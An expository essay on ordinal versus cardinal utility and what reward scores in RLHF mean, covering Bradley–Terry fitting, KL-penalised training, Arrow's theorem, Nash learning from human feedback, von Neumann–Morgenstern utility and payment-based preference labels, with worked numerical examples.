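# Cardinal and Ordinal Utility in Reward Modeling and Preference Aggregation

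## What utility numbers and reward scores can mean

A utility function assigns a number to each of a person's options, with higher numbers for the options they prefer. Suppose someone prefers answer A to answer B, and B to C, and a utility function assigns the three answers 3, 2 and 0. Economists have disagreed for more than a century about whether such numbers hold any information beyond the order. Vilfredo Pareto, John Hicks and Kenneth Arrow worked with the order alone, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's choices between gambles can also give meaning to the gaps between the numbers. AI developers face a version of the same question because one standard way of training a chatbot turns people's choices between pairs of answers into numerical scores.

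### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The two views differ on which changes to the numbers leave their information intact.

Ordinal utilities are numbers that represent only how a person ranks options, with u(A) greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Any increasing transformation of u represents the preferences equally well, even if it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), such numbers exist only if the preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C).

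Cardinal utility lets us compare the differences between utilities as well as their order. To preserve those comparisons, u can be replaced only by au + b with a > 0, where a changes the unit and b moves the zero. Temperature works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C, which remains true in Fahrenheit. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces how economists arrived at this definition between 1909 and 1944, at first without using the word "cardinal" for it.

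The numbers 3, 2 and 0 show what is at stake.

| | A | B | C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| u squared | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 10u + 5 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Squaring keeps the ranking but changes which gap is larger. In the first row, the gap between B and C is larger (2 against 1), while in the second, the gap between A and B is larger (5 against 4). An ordinalist treats the two rows as the same utility function, so the question of which gap is larger has no answer. A cardinalist thinks at most one of them can be right. Both would treat the third row as equivalent to the first, since the gap between B and C is still twice the gap between A and B.

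Even a cardinalist should not read the first row as showing that A is one and a half times as good as B, because the ratio is 3/2 in that row but 35/25 in the third. Ratios of levels are meaningful only on a scale with a natural zero, such as length but not Celsius temperature. Ratios of gaps between levels do stay the same, and "preference strength", meaning how much more a person prefers one option to another, requires only these.

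### Levels and differences, within and between people

Utility comparisons between two people can concern differences or levels. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines deciding which friend should get a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. One natural choice is the friend who would enjoy it most. Making that choice means comparing differences, such as how much Ann would gain from the ticket and how much Ben would. Whether Ann is better off than Ben, with or without the ticket, is a separate question about levels.

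Utility levels and utility differences can also be compared within a single person. Comparing levels is easy, because a person who chooses A over B has shown that A has the higher utility for them. Ordinalists and cardinalists disagree about whether differences can be meaningfully compared.

Different moral theories require different comparisons between people. A utilitarian wants the largest sum of utilities (or the largest average, which is equivalent for a fixed population), and so needs to compare Ann's gains with Ben's losses but doesn't need to know which of them is worse off. The utility version of John Rawls's theory of justice judges a society by its worst-off member, so it requires comparing people's levels of utility but not their gains and losses.

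Harsanyi then points out that anyone who compares utility differences across people is already a cardinalist. Suppose that Ann would gain more by moving from C to B than Ben would from the concert ticket, and that Ben would gain more from the ticket than Ann would by moving from B to A. Then Ann's step from C to B is bigger than her step from B to A. This compares differences within Ann's own utility, by way of Ben's gain, and it rules out the squared numbers. With enough such comparisons, we can build a cardinal utility function for each of them. So an ordinalist may reject all interpersonal comparisons, or accept comparisons of levels, but cannot consistently accept comparisons of differences.

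The implication does not run the other way. One can think that Ann's gaps are perfectly real and still deny that anyone can set them beside Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* expresses each position by the transformations it permits:

| Comparisons that make sense | Permitted changes to the numbers |
|---|---|
| Levels within each person | Any increasing transformation, a different one for each person |
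| Levels within and between people | Any increasing transformation, the same one for everybody |
| Levels and differences within each person | au + b, with each person's own a and b |
| The above, plus differences between people | au + b, with a shared a and each person's own b |
| Levels and differences, within and between people | au + b, with a and b both shared |

In the third row, Ann's 3, 2, 0 may become 30, 20, 0 while Ben's numbers stay the same. The gaps between her numbers keep their proportions, but the sum of her utilities and his then depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. A utilitarian therefore needs the information in the fourth row, and having only the third row's causes problems when developers pool many people's labels.

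### How choices become scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preference data and fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score. It is usually itself a language model, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. It mostly covers style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify by other means, while for tasks such as mathematics, developers can often check an answer directly and reward the model for being right.

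To create preference data, a person reads a prompt and two answers, then picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person picked the second answer, and the label records only that choice. Sometimes people rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers made 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

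Some developers ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Anthropic's interface in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) let workers mark the strength of each preference. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark and treated the rest as yes-or-no votes of equal weight. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone still trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected".

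To get from votes to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For answers y and y′ with scores r(y) and r(y′),

P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. Two answers with equal scores therefore split the votes evenly, and as one answer's lead in score grows, its chance of winning approaches 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to motivate the formula, in which each answer has a hidden reward for the person judging and random noise with a particular distribution disturbs the comparison.

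Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. For each vote, with y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the model pays a logistic loss of

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points behind. If 73 of 100 votes on a single pair go to y, widening the gap in y's favor reduces the loss on those 73 votes and increases it on the other 27. The total loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.73, which is a gap of about 1, so the split in the votes determines the size of the gap. If all 100 votes had gone to y, a wider gap would always have reduced the loss, and no finite gap would have been best.

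*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for any two answers to a prompt. The reward model therefore has to estimate how votes between the two would split, using data from similar prompts and answers. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

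The last step is to train the language model on the scores. Left to chase reward freely, it would drift towards odd text on which the reward model is wrong, so developers add a KL penalty, a cost for moving its probabilities away from those of the starting model, π_base. The training maximizes the average reward minus 1/β times this cost, so β is the weight on reward relative to the penalty. If the training succeeds completely, the probability of each answer is

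π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)).

Each answer's target probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by an exponential of its score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to reach the same target by training the language model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. The β in that paper is the weight on the penalty, so it is the reciprocal of the β used here.

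The exponential makes the sizes of the scores matter a great deal. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A, B or C, and β is 1. With scores of 3, 2 and 0, the trained model gives A about 70.5% of the time, B 26% and C 3.5%. With scores of 9, 4 and 0 it gives A 99.3% of the time and almost never gives C. The ranking is identical, but a user would notice the difference. (Without any penalty, the ideal model would give A every time in both cases, and for this one prompt the ranking would have been enough.)

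### What a gap of one point amounts to

Running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards converts any win rate into a gap between scores: the gap is the logarithm of the odds.

| Win rate | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | about 1 |
| 88% | 7.3 to 1 | about 2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 4.6 |

Reward scores fitted to yes-or-no votes have an arbitrary zero but not an arbitrary unit. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted votes nor, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the ideal trained model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Doubling every score, however, turns a predicted 73% into 88%, which the votes can show to be false. Squaring the scores distorts the predictions even more. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 for answers A, B and C predict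 that A beats B 73% of the time and that B beats C 88% of the time, while their squares predict 99.3% and 98.2%. Enough votes could distinguish the two sets of scores, but a ranking alone could not, because both sets put the answers in the same order.

The scores can forecast votes well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared predicted and actual win rates on held-out comparisons. The reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, and one trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. However, good calibration on these comparisons did not guarantee reliable forecasts once training pushed the language model towards much higher scores.

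A forecast of how often people will choose y may not measure how much they prefer it. The two plausibly go together, because people waver when two options are close and rarely waver when one is far better. But there are at least three reasons to doubt that they do.

The sizes of the gaps between reward scores depend on the assumed noise. Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve, which makes the gap for a 99% win rate 4.6 times the gap for a 73% win rate. The cumulative normal curve is about as plausible, and it gives gaps of about 2.33 and 0.61, a ratio of 3.8. No change of unit can reconcile these ratios.

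People also differ in how reliably they pick the option they prefer. If η is this choice sharpness and u is the person's utility, the chance of choosing y over y′ is σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))), where σ is the logistic function. Someone with η = 2 and a utility gap of 1 chooses y 88% of the time, and so does someone with η = 1 and a gap of 2. For one person with a constant η, the value of η only sets the unit of utility. When comparing two people, however, equal win rates need not reflect equal gains in utility.

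*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that choice frequencies can badly misstate how important an improvement is, because Bradley–Terry treats two improvements as equal whenever people choose them equally often. Suppose that 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and that 99% prefer a safe drug dose to a dangerous one. Bradley–Terry gives both pairs a reward gap of about 4.6. Across most ordinary pairs of answers, how consistently people choose may be a fair guide to what matters to them, or it may mainly reflect how easy the two answers are to tell apart. We can't tell which from the votes alone.

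## The case that rankings are enough

Nineteenth-century economists such as Alfred Marshall and Léon Walras thought utility was a quantity they could measure, given enough facts. Vilfredo Pareto found that he could do without a measurable quantity and start from a scale of preferences, which records only which bundles of goods a person would choose over which others. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, Hicks and Allen (1934) explain that nobody can recover a particular utility function from such a scale, because any function that gives higher numbers to preferred bundles fits the person's choices equally well.

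### Prices without measured satisfaction

Price theory had relied on marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good. If the utility numbers are arbitrary, so are the extras. Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution: the amount of good Y that would just make up for losing a marginal unit of good X. This equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities, u_X / u_Y. If we replace u by any smoothly increasing function of it, v = f(u), then

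v_X = f′(u) · u_X and v_Y = f′(u) · u_Y,

so v_X / v_Y = u_X / u_Y.

For example, suppose someone with 2 units of X and 6 of Y has the utility function u = XY. The marginal utilities are 6 and 2, so at the margin this person would accept three units of Y for one of X. Squaring u changes the marginal utilities to 144 and 48, but the rate is still 3. If X costs only twice as much as Y, the person does better by buying more X and less Y, and will keep switching until the rate equals the price ratio. We can predict these purchases without knowing how much satisfaction they bring.

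Some older ideas, such as diminishing marginal utility, have no meaning in an ordinal theory. The utility functions √X and X rank quantities of X identically, but only √X shows diminishing marginal utility. Hicks and Allen therefore replaced diminishing marginal utility with a condition on substitution. The more Y a person has already accepted in exchange for X, the more Y they need to make up for losing another unit of X.

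Francis Edgeworth had defended measurable utility on the grounds that theories of public finance depended on it. Hicks and Allen replied that those theories could be restored later as a special case by adding an ethical postulate. I think this is the most attractive part of the ordinal view.

Someone who believes that a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one has to defend that belief as an ethical claim, not a measurement.

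Moscati (2013), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras really cardinalists?*, argues that the economists before the ordinalists thought measuring something meant finding its ratio to a unit, as with length. This demands more than comparing gaps, so their view was not the cardinal theory that popular histories often say the ordinalists overthrew. In *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, Moscati traces the modern notion to a discussion that Pareto himself began about whether people can rank transitions, for example, whether moving from C to B would be a bigger improvement than moving from B to A. The debate was liveliest between 1934 and 1938. So the ordinalists knew about cardinal utility, but their difficulty with it was that a person choosing among A, B and C never has to compare one move with another.

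### Comparisons between people

Lionel Robbins raised a similar objection to comparing two people's utilities. He argued in 1932 that such comparisons are impossible because introspection does not let anyone measure what goes on in another person's mind. On this view, a government that taxes Ann to help Ben may be doing the right thing, but economists cannot claim as a scientific finding that Ben gained more than Ann lost, because no observation could show it.

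In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) quotes this passage and accepts that the evidence doesn't settle such comparisons, but denies that this makes them impossible. He compares them to translation, where rival translations might fit everything a speaker says and does, yet long-standing conventions let us settle on one. We could likewise adopt a convention that links some observable sign to utility in the same way for everybody. An ordinalist can accept all this and still point out that we would be judging whose gain is larger by convention rather than by evidence.

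### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could rank its options if Robbins was right. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", so even if we could measure how strongly Ann prefers A to B, we could not tell whether that was strong enough to outweigh Ben's opposite preference. Arrow therefore studied methods that use only each person's ranking.

Majority voting is the obvious method to try, and three voters are enough to break it.

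| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. It gives whoever sets the agenda a good deal of power over the result. If the group votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins, but if it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins.

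Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

1. Unrestricted domain: the method works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: it always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
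3. Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
4. Nondictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

With three or more options, no method for combining the rankings of a finite group of two or more people satisfies all five.

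The proof for two people is short. Suppose the group sides with Ann when she prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A. Let Ann rank the options A, B, C and let Ben rank them B, C, A. The group puts A above B by assumption, and B above C because both people do, so it must put A above C. Only Ann prefers A to C, so by independence the group sides with her whenever she prefers A to C and Ben prefers C to A. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that the group sides with Ann on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

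The same reasoning applies to Ben. To avoid a dictator, the group must call a tie whenever the two disagree. Now suppose Ann ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, and Ben ranks them C, A, B. They agree that A is better than B, and they disagree about B and C, so the group puts A above B and ties B with C. That puts A above C, but Ann and Ben disagree about A and C too, so those two should tie.

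Independence is the most often disputed condition. Arrow defended it with a story in which a community gives its wine-lovers more wine and less bread than its abstainers, and then all the wine is destroyed.

Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get extra bread, because tastes for things nobody can have should not affect how people share what remains.

Giving points for positions in a ranking breaks this condition. In Arrow's example, two voters rank four candidates in the order X, Y, Z, W, and a third ranks them Z, W, X, Y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, X beats Z by 10 points to 8. If Y drops out, leaving 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, X and Z tie on 7, even though every voter prefers X to Y.

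One can read such a points system as an indirect measure of preference strength, since the third voter's support for Z over X counts for more when that voter ranks W between them. Arrow's conditions rule out this indirect measure as well as any direct one. He restated the theorem accordingly: without interpersonal comparisons of utility, any satisfactory method that works for a wide range of rankings is either dictatorial or imposed, meaning it fixes some group preference in advance.

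Amartya Sen and John Harsanyi later responded to the theorem by allowing comparisons of utility between people. Arrow excluded such comparisons and proposed giving up the first condition instead. If the members of a group share enough of their values, some combinations of rankings will never arise, and the group may be able to rank its options consistently. Ordinalists can therefore accept the theorem without giving up their view, but they have to admit that some groups will disagree too much to have a collective ranking.

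### Reward models that only sort answers

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. If r is the true utility and r̂ the learned score, they require that r̂(y) > r̂(y′) for any two answers y and y′ with r(y) > r(y′). Any strictly increasing transformation of r meets this requirement, as in Pareto's ordinal theory of utility.

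The Bradley–Terry model requires more than this, because the gaps between its scores must also match how the votes split. Sun and colleagues replace it with an ordinary classifier. They split each comparison into two examples, labeling one answer "won" and the other "lost", and train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that answer alone. The reward score is the log-odds that the classifier assigns to "won". A better answer wins more often against the same pool of rivals, so with enough data the scores should come out in the right order, even though the gaps no longer predict how votes would split between two particular answers.

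To test this, the researchers generated answers with six language models: three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models stood in for human annotators, with random errors that were more frequent when two answers had similar scores. Across more than 12,000 runs, the researchers varied factors including the error rate, from 5% to 38%, and the number of comparisons, from 5,000 to 40,000. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers and measured the quality of that pick by the stand-in annotator's own score.

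The classifiers generally picked better answers than Bradley–Terry, whatever the amount of data, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated errors followed the same logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes, so a wrong assumption about how annotators choose cannot explain why it generally did worse.

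This is good evidence that a reward model can sort answers well without getting the gaps between them right. But it isn't evidence that a reward model only has to sort, because the test was to pick the best of 500 answers, which uses only their order. Sun and colleagues chose that test partly because fine-tuning a language model for each of 12,000 setups would have taken too much compute. Their theory also isn't purely ordinal, because it assumes that annotators make fewer mistakes when the utility gap between two answers is larger. A strict ordinalist would not accept that one gap can be larger than another.

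### Training without scores

Even a purely ordinal reward model gives each answer one number, and no set of numbers can represent a cycle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each vote equally often on every pair, and we fit Bradley–Terry scores to their votes. By symmetry, the three answers get equal scores, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual votes split two to one.

Nash learning from human feedback, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, replaces the scores with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Developers can compare two policies, or ways of assigning probabilities to answers, by drawing an answer from each and working out how often people would prefer the first policy's answer. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average.

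For a single prompt with finitely many answers and no KL penalty, the solution is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. Take the three voters again, and suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Each majority wins by 2/3 to 1/3, a margin of 1/3. The policy's average margin is

- (c − b)/3 against a rival that always gives A,
- (a − c)/3 against one that always gives B,
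- (b − a)/3 against one that always gives C.

These are all non-negative only if c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so all three probabilities must be one third. That policy ties with every rival, including those that mix their answers. Playing at random is the safest way to play rock-paper-scissors for the same reason.

The maximal lottery differs from the result of reward-based training when the starting model favors one answer. Suppose the model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Because the three answers have equal reward scores, RLHF would leave these probabilities unchanged. But a rival that always gave C would win about 62% of comparisons with this model, counting identical answers as half a win. The maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third, regardless of where the model started.

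A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to answers instead of ranking them, so it does not have to meet Arrow's demand for a social ordering. It still uses no information about how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another. The sizes of the majorities can affect the probabilities. In a three-way cycle, for example, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. But the margins depend only on how many people prefer each answer, and if one answer beats each of the others by even 51% to 49%, the lottery selects it every time.

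A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to solve this game exactly, so developers approximate the solution through self-play, training the policy against successive versions of itself.

### When the gaps change the trained model

Whether order is enough depends on what developers do with the scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so any increasing transformation of the scores leads to the same pick. But in training with a KL penalty, the size of the gap between two answers' scores matters, because training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by e^(β × gap).

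Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under the starting model. The table gives the chance of ending up with the better one.

| Method | Score gap of 1 | Score gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Training with a KL penalty, β = 1 | 73% | 99.3% |

Both columns have the same ranking. Best-of-2 sampling returns the worse answer only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time regardless of the gap between the answers. With the penalty, a larger gap makes the worse answer much rarer.

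An ordinalist might object that adjusting β can make up for a different score gap, since a gap of 1 with β = 5 also gives 99.3%. This works for any single pair of answers but not always for three. For example, no single β can make scores of 9, 4 and 0 behave like 3, 2 and 0, because it would have to shrink the first gap from 5 to 1 and the second from 4 to 2. The trained model stays the same if a constant is added to every score, or if every score is multiplied by a positive number a and β is divided by a. These are the changes that cardinal utility permits, so training with a KL penalty uses reward scores as cardinal utilities, even if the developers consider them ordinal.

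The size of a reward gap also matters across prompts, because developers normally use one β for all of them. If a reward model penalizes a spelling mistake and a dangerous drug dose equally, and the two were equally common before training, the trained model will produce them equally often.

Nash learning has the same issue once developers add a KL penalty. If two answers are equally likely before training and a share p of people prefer the first, its log-odds in the trained model are (p − ½)/τ, where τ is the weight on the penalty. With τ = 0.2, a 60% majority gives the preferred answer a 62% chance and a 90% majority gives it 88%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the result alone. An ordinalist could still accept this, because p only measures how often people choose the first answer. An ordinalist could defend Bradley–Terry gaps in the same way, by reading them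 as records of how votes split rather than as strengths of preference.

Even without a penalty, rankings can also fall short when developers have to choose between policies that mix good and bad answers. Suppose one model always gives B, and another gives A half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0, the mixture averages 1.5, which is lower than B's 2. If they score 9, 4 and 0, it averages 4.5, which is higher than B's 4. Both sets of scores fit a person who ranks A above B and B above C, so we can't tell from the ranking which model that person would prefer. We would need to ask whether they would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C.

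## The case that strength of preference must be measured

Suppose Ann and Ben both rank A above B and B above C, and we offer each of them B for certain or an even chance of A or C. Ann takes B, and Ben takes the gamble. We would expect these choices if Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0 and Ben's are 9, 4 and 0. Their rankings are the same, so the difference in their choices has to come from the relative sizes of the gaps between those utilities.

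### Gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to turn choices like these into numbers. Their theorem is about preferences over gambles, which give each outcome some probability. (A certain outcome counts as a gamble too.) It rests on four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state roughly as follows:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
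2. Transitivity: the same condition that ordinal utility places on rankings of options, applied to gambles.
3. Independence: if one gamble is better than another, adding the same chance of a third gamble to both doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if one gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the best and worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.

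Anyone who satisfies these axioms has a utility function u such that they always prefer the gamble with the higher average utility. The only other functions with this property are au + b with a > 0, so u is cardinal.

We can measure Ann's utilities by setting A at 1 and C at 0, then finding the probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. That p is her utility for B, which is 2/3. The same method gives 4/9 for Ben. These are their original numbers for B, with Ann's divided by 3 and Ben's by 9.

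Independence lets us swap B for its equivalent gamble wherever B appears. For Ann, an even chance of A or B is therefore as good as a 5/6 chance of A and a 1/6 chance of C. The even chance has a utility of 5/6, the average of A's utility of 1 and B's utility of 2/3.

Ordinalists objected to cardinal utility because someone choosing among A, B and C never has to compare the gap between A and B with the gap between B and C, but someone choosing between gambles does. Harsanyi points out that inequalities between utility differences correspond to preferences between 50–50 gambles. For example, Ben's gap between A and B is larger than his gap between B and C exactly when he prefers an even chance of A or C to B for certain.

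Arrow and Rawls objected that such numbers only express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Perhaps the three answers would give both Ann and Ben 9, 4 and 0 units of satisfaction, and Ann is just more cautious. If Ann judges gambles by the average square root of satisfaction, her choices satisfy all four axioms, and the method gives her utilities of 3, 2 and 0.

Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, replied that the theory leaves out any utility from gambling itself, such as enjoyment of the suspense. Its utilities are meant to reflect only how someone values outcomes. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because Ann can be cautious without feeling any pleasure or distress from gambling.

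Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed this version of the objection, arguing that the theorem doesn't guarantee that gaps in gamble-based utility match gaps in well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" had one precise scale to begin with. The phrase "twice the size" is imprecise in the same way, since a box twice the size of another could have twice the side length or twice the volume. Gambles would then be one reasonable way to make "well-being" precise. Another would be to ask Ann directly whether swapping C for B is a bigger improvement than swapping B for A, and her answer might not match her gambles.

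This dispute seems less important for choosing between models than it is in ethics. A model that gives A half the time and C the other half is a gamble for its user. If Ann would rather have a model that always gives B, the developer should know that, whether she prefers it out of caution or because of how much B satisfies her.

A more practical difficulty is that many people violate the axioms. In Maurice Allais's example, people often prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With amounts in millions, the first choice requires 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) and the second requires the opposite, so no utility function fits both. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory fails to capture such preferences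 because it leaves out part of what makes a choice instrumentally rational.

### Choice frequencies

Reward models usually get their gaps from votes instead of gambles. In 1958 Gérard Debreu gave conditions, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, under which choice frequencies determine a cardinal utility function. If P(x, y) is the chance that a person chooses x over y, the conditions are:

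1. P(x, y) + P(y, x) = 1.
2. If P(w, x) ≤ P(y, z), then P(w, y) ≤ P(x, z).
3. The options are rich enough that, for any probability between P(x, w) and P(y, w), some option z beats w with exactly that probability.

A utility function then exists for which larger gaps always go with higher win rates, and it is unique up to au + b. The second condition comes from rearranging u(w) − u(x) ≤ u(y) − u(z) into u(w) − u(y) ≤ u(x) − u(z).

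The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the curve linking gaps to win rates is logistic, so odds multiply. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, A should beat C about 95.3% of the time. A cumulative normal curve would predict about 96.4%. Distinguishing the two would take more than a thousand votes on A against C alone, so developers can't easily check which curve is right.

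A bigger problem is that a win rate may reflect how easy a difference is to see. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a safe one, the same answer with a spelling mistake, and one with a dangerous drug dose but no spelling mistake. If the safe answer beats each of the others 99% of the time, Debreu's second condition implies that people would split evenly between the misspelled answer and the dangerous one. Presumably, though, almost everyone would choose the misspelled one.

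In this case, a direct vote would reveal the error. But a developer may have to choose between fixing a spelling mistake in one conversation and a dangerous dose in another, and nobody votes on that choice.

Most preference datasets have one vote per pair, which is too few to show whether the spelling correction and the safe dose have different true win rates. A defender of Bradley–Terry could argue that the rates probably do differ, perhaps 99% for the spelling correction and 99.99% for the safe dose, which would make the gaps 4.6 and 9.2. Telling those rates apart with much confidence would take about 300 votes on each pair.

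### Asking how much better an answer is

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no training method that learns only which answers win can always find the model an evaluator likes best. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two possible evaluators agree about this but differ in how much they care about each prompt.

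| | Value of the better medical answer | Value of the better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 5 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second evaluator | 1 | 5 | Model 2 |

Both evaluators would give the same labels, so the training method would select the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model. Collecting more labels of this kind would not help.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain no informative noise. If evaluators made more mistakes when they cared less, repeated votes could show that the first evaluator cared little about the poem. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out recovering strength from choice frequencies, and the case against doing so depends on the spelling example and the shortage of repeated votes. The theorem also creates no problem when one model is better on every prompt, but real training does seem to involve trade-offs. In a run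 of direct preference optimization (DPO), 27 of the 100 validation examples the researchers tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The researchers' solution was to ask people the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If r is the reward score and w the stated payment for moving from y to y′, training minimizes

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

If the payments cover every prompt and answer, maximizing the average score selects the model the evaluator prefers. This assumes that the evaluator satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and values money linearly, so that a $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements. The scores can have a different zero for each prompt, but they must all use the same unit.

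Five labelers gave more than 25,000 judgments on answers from Anthropic's preference data and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They reported that stating a payment took 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. One randomly selected high-value label was 6.34, for a proper explanation of data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?". A low-value label was 0.13, for a somewhat more formal and informative account of the nuclear family.

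In the most direct test, labelers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better answer to each prompt, stated a payment, and separately said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favored the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on votes. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the success rates were 91.67% and 33.33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct if the labeler was indifferent.)

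This is fairly good evidence that the payments contained information the votes lacked, at least about the same labelers' preferences. But the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the result may overstate the benefit.

They also used the payments to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model and compared it with the same model trained on votes using ordinary DPO. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which pairs differed in substance and which in style.

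| Measure | Trained on votes | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the preferred answer on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model got about as many pairs right, but the ones it got right were worth more, and it did worse on style. We would expect this if payments shifted the model toward the more valuable improvements.

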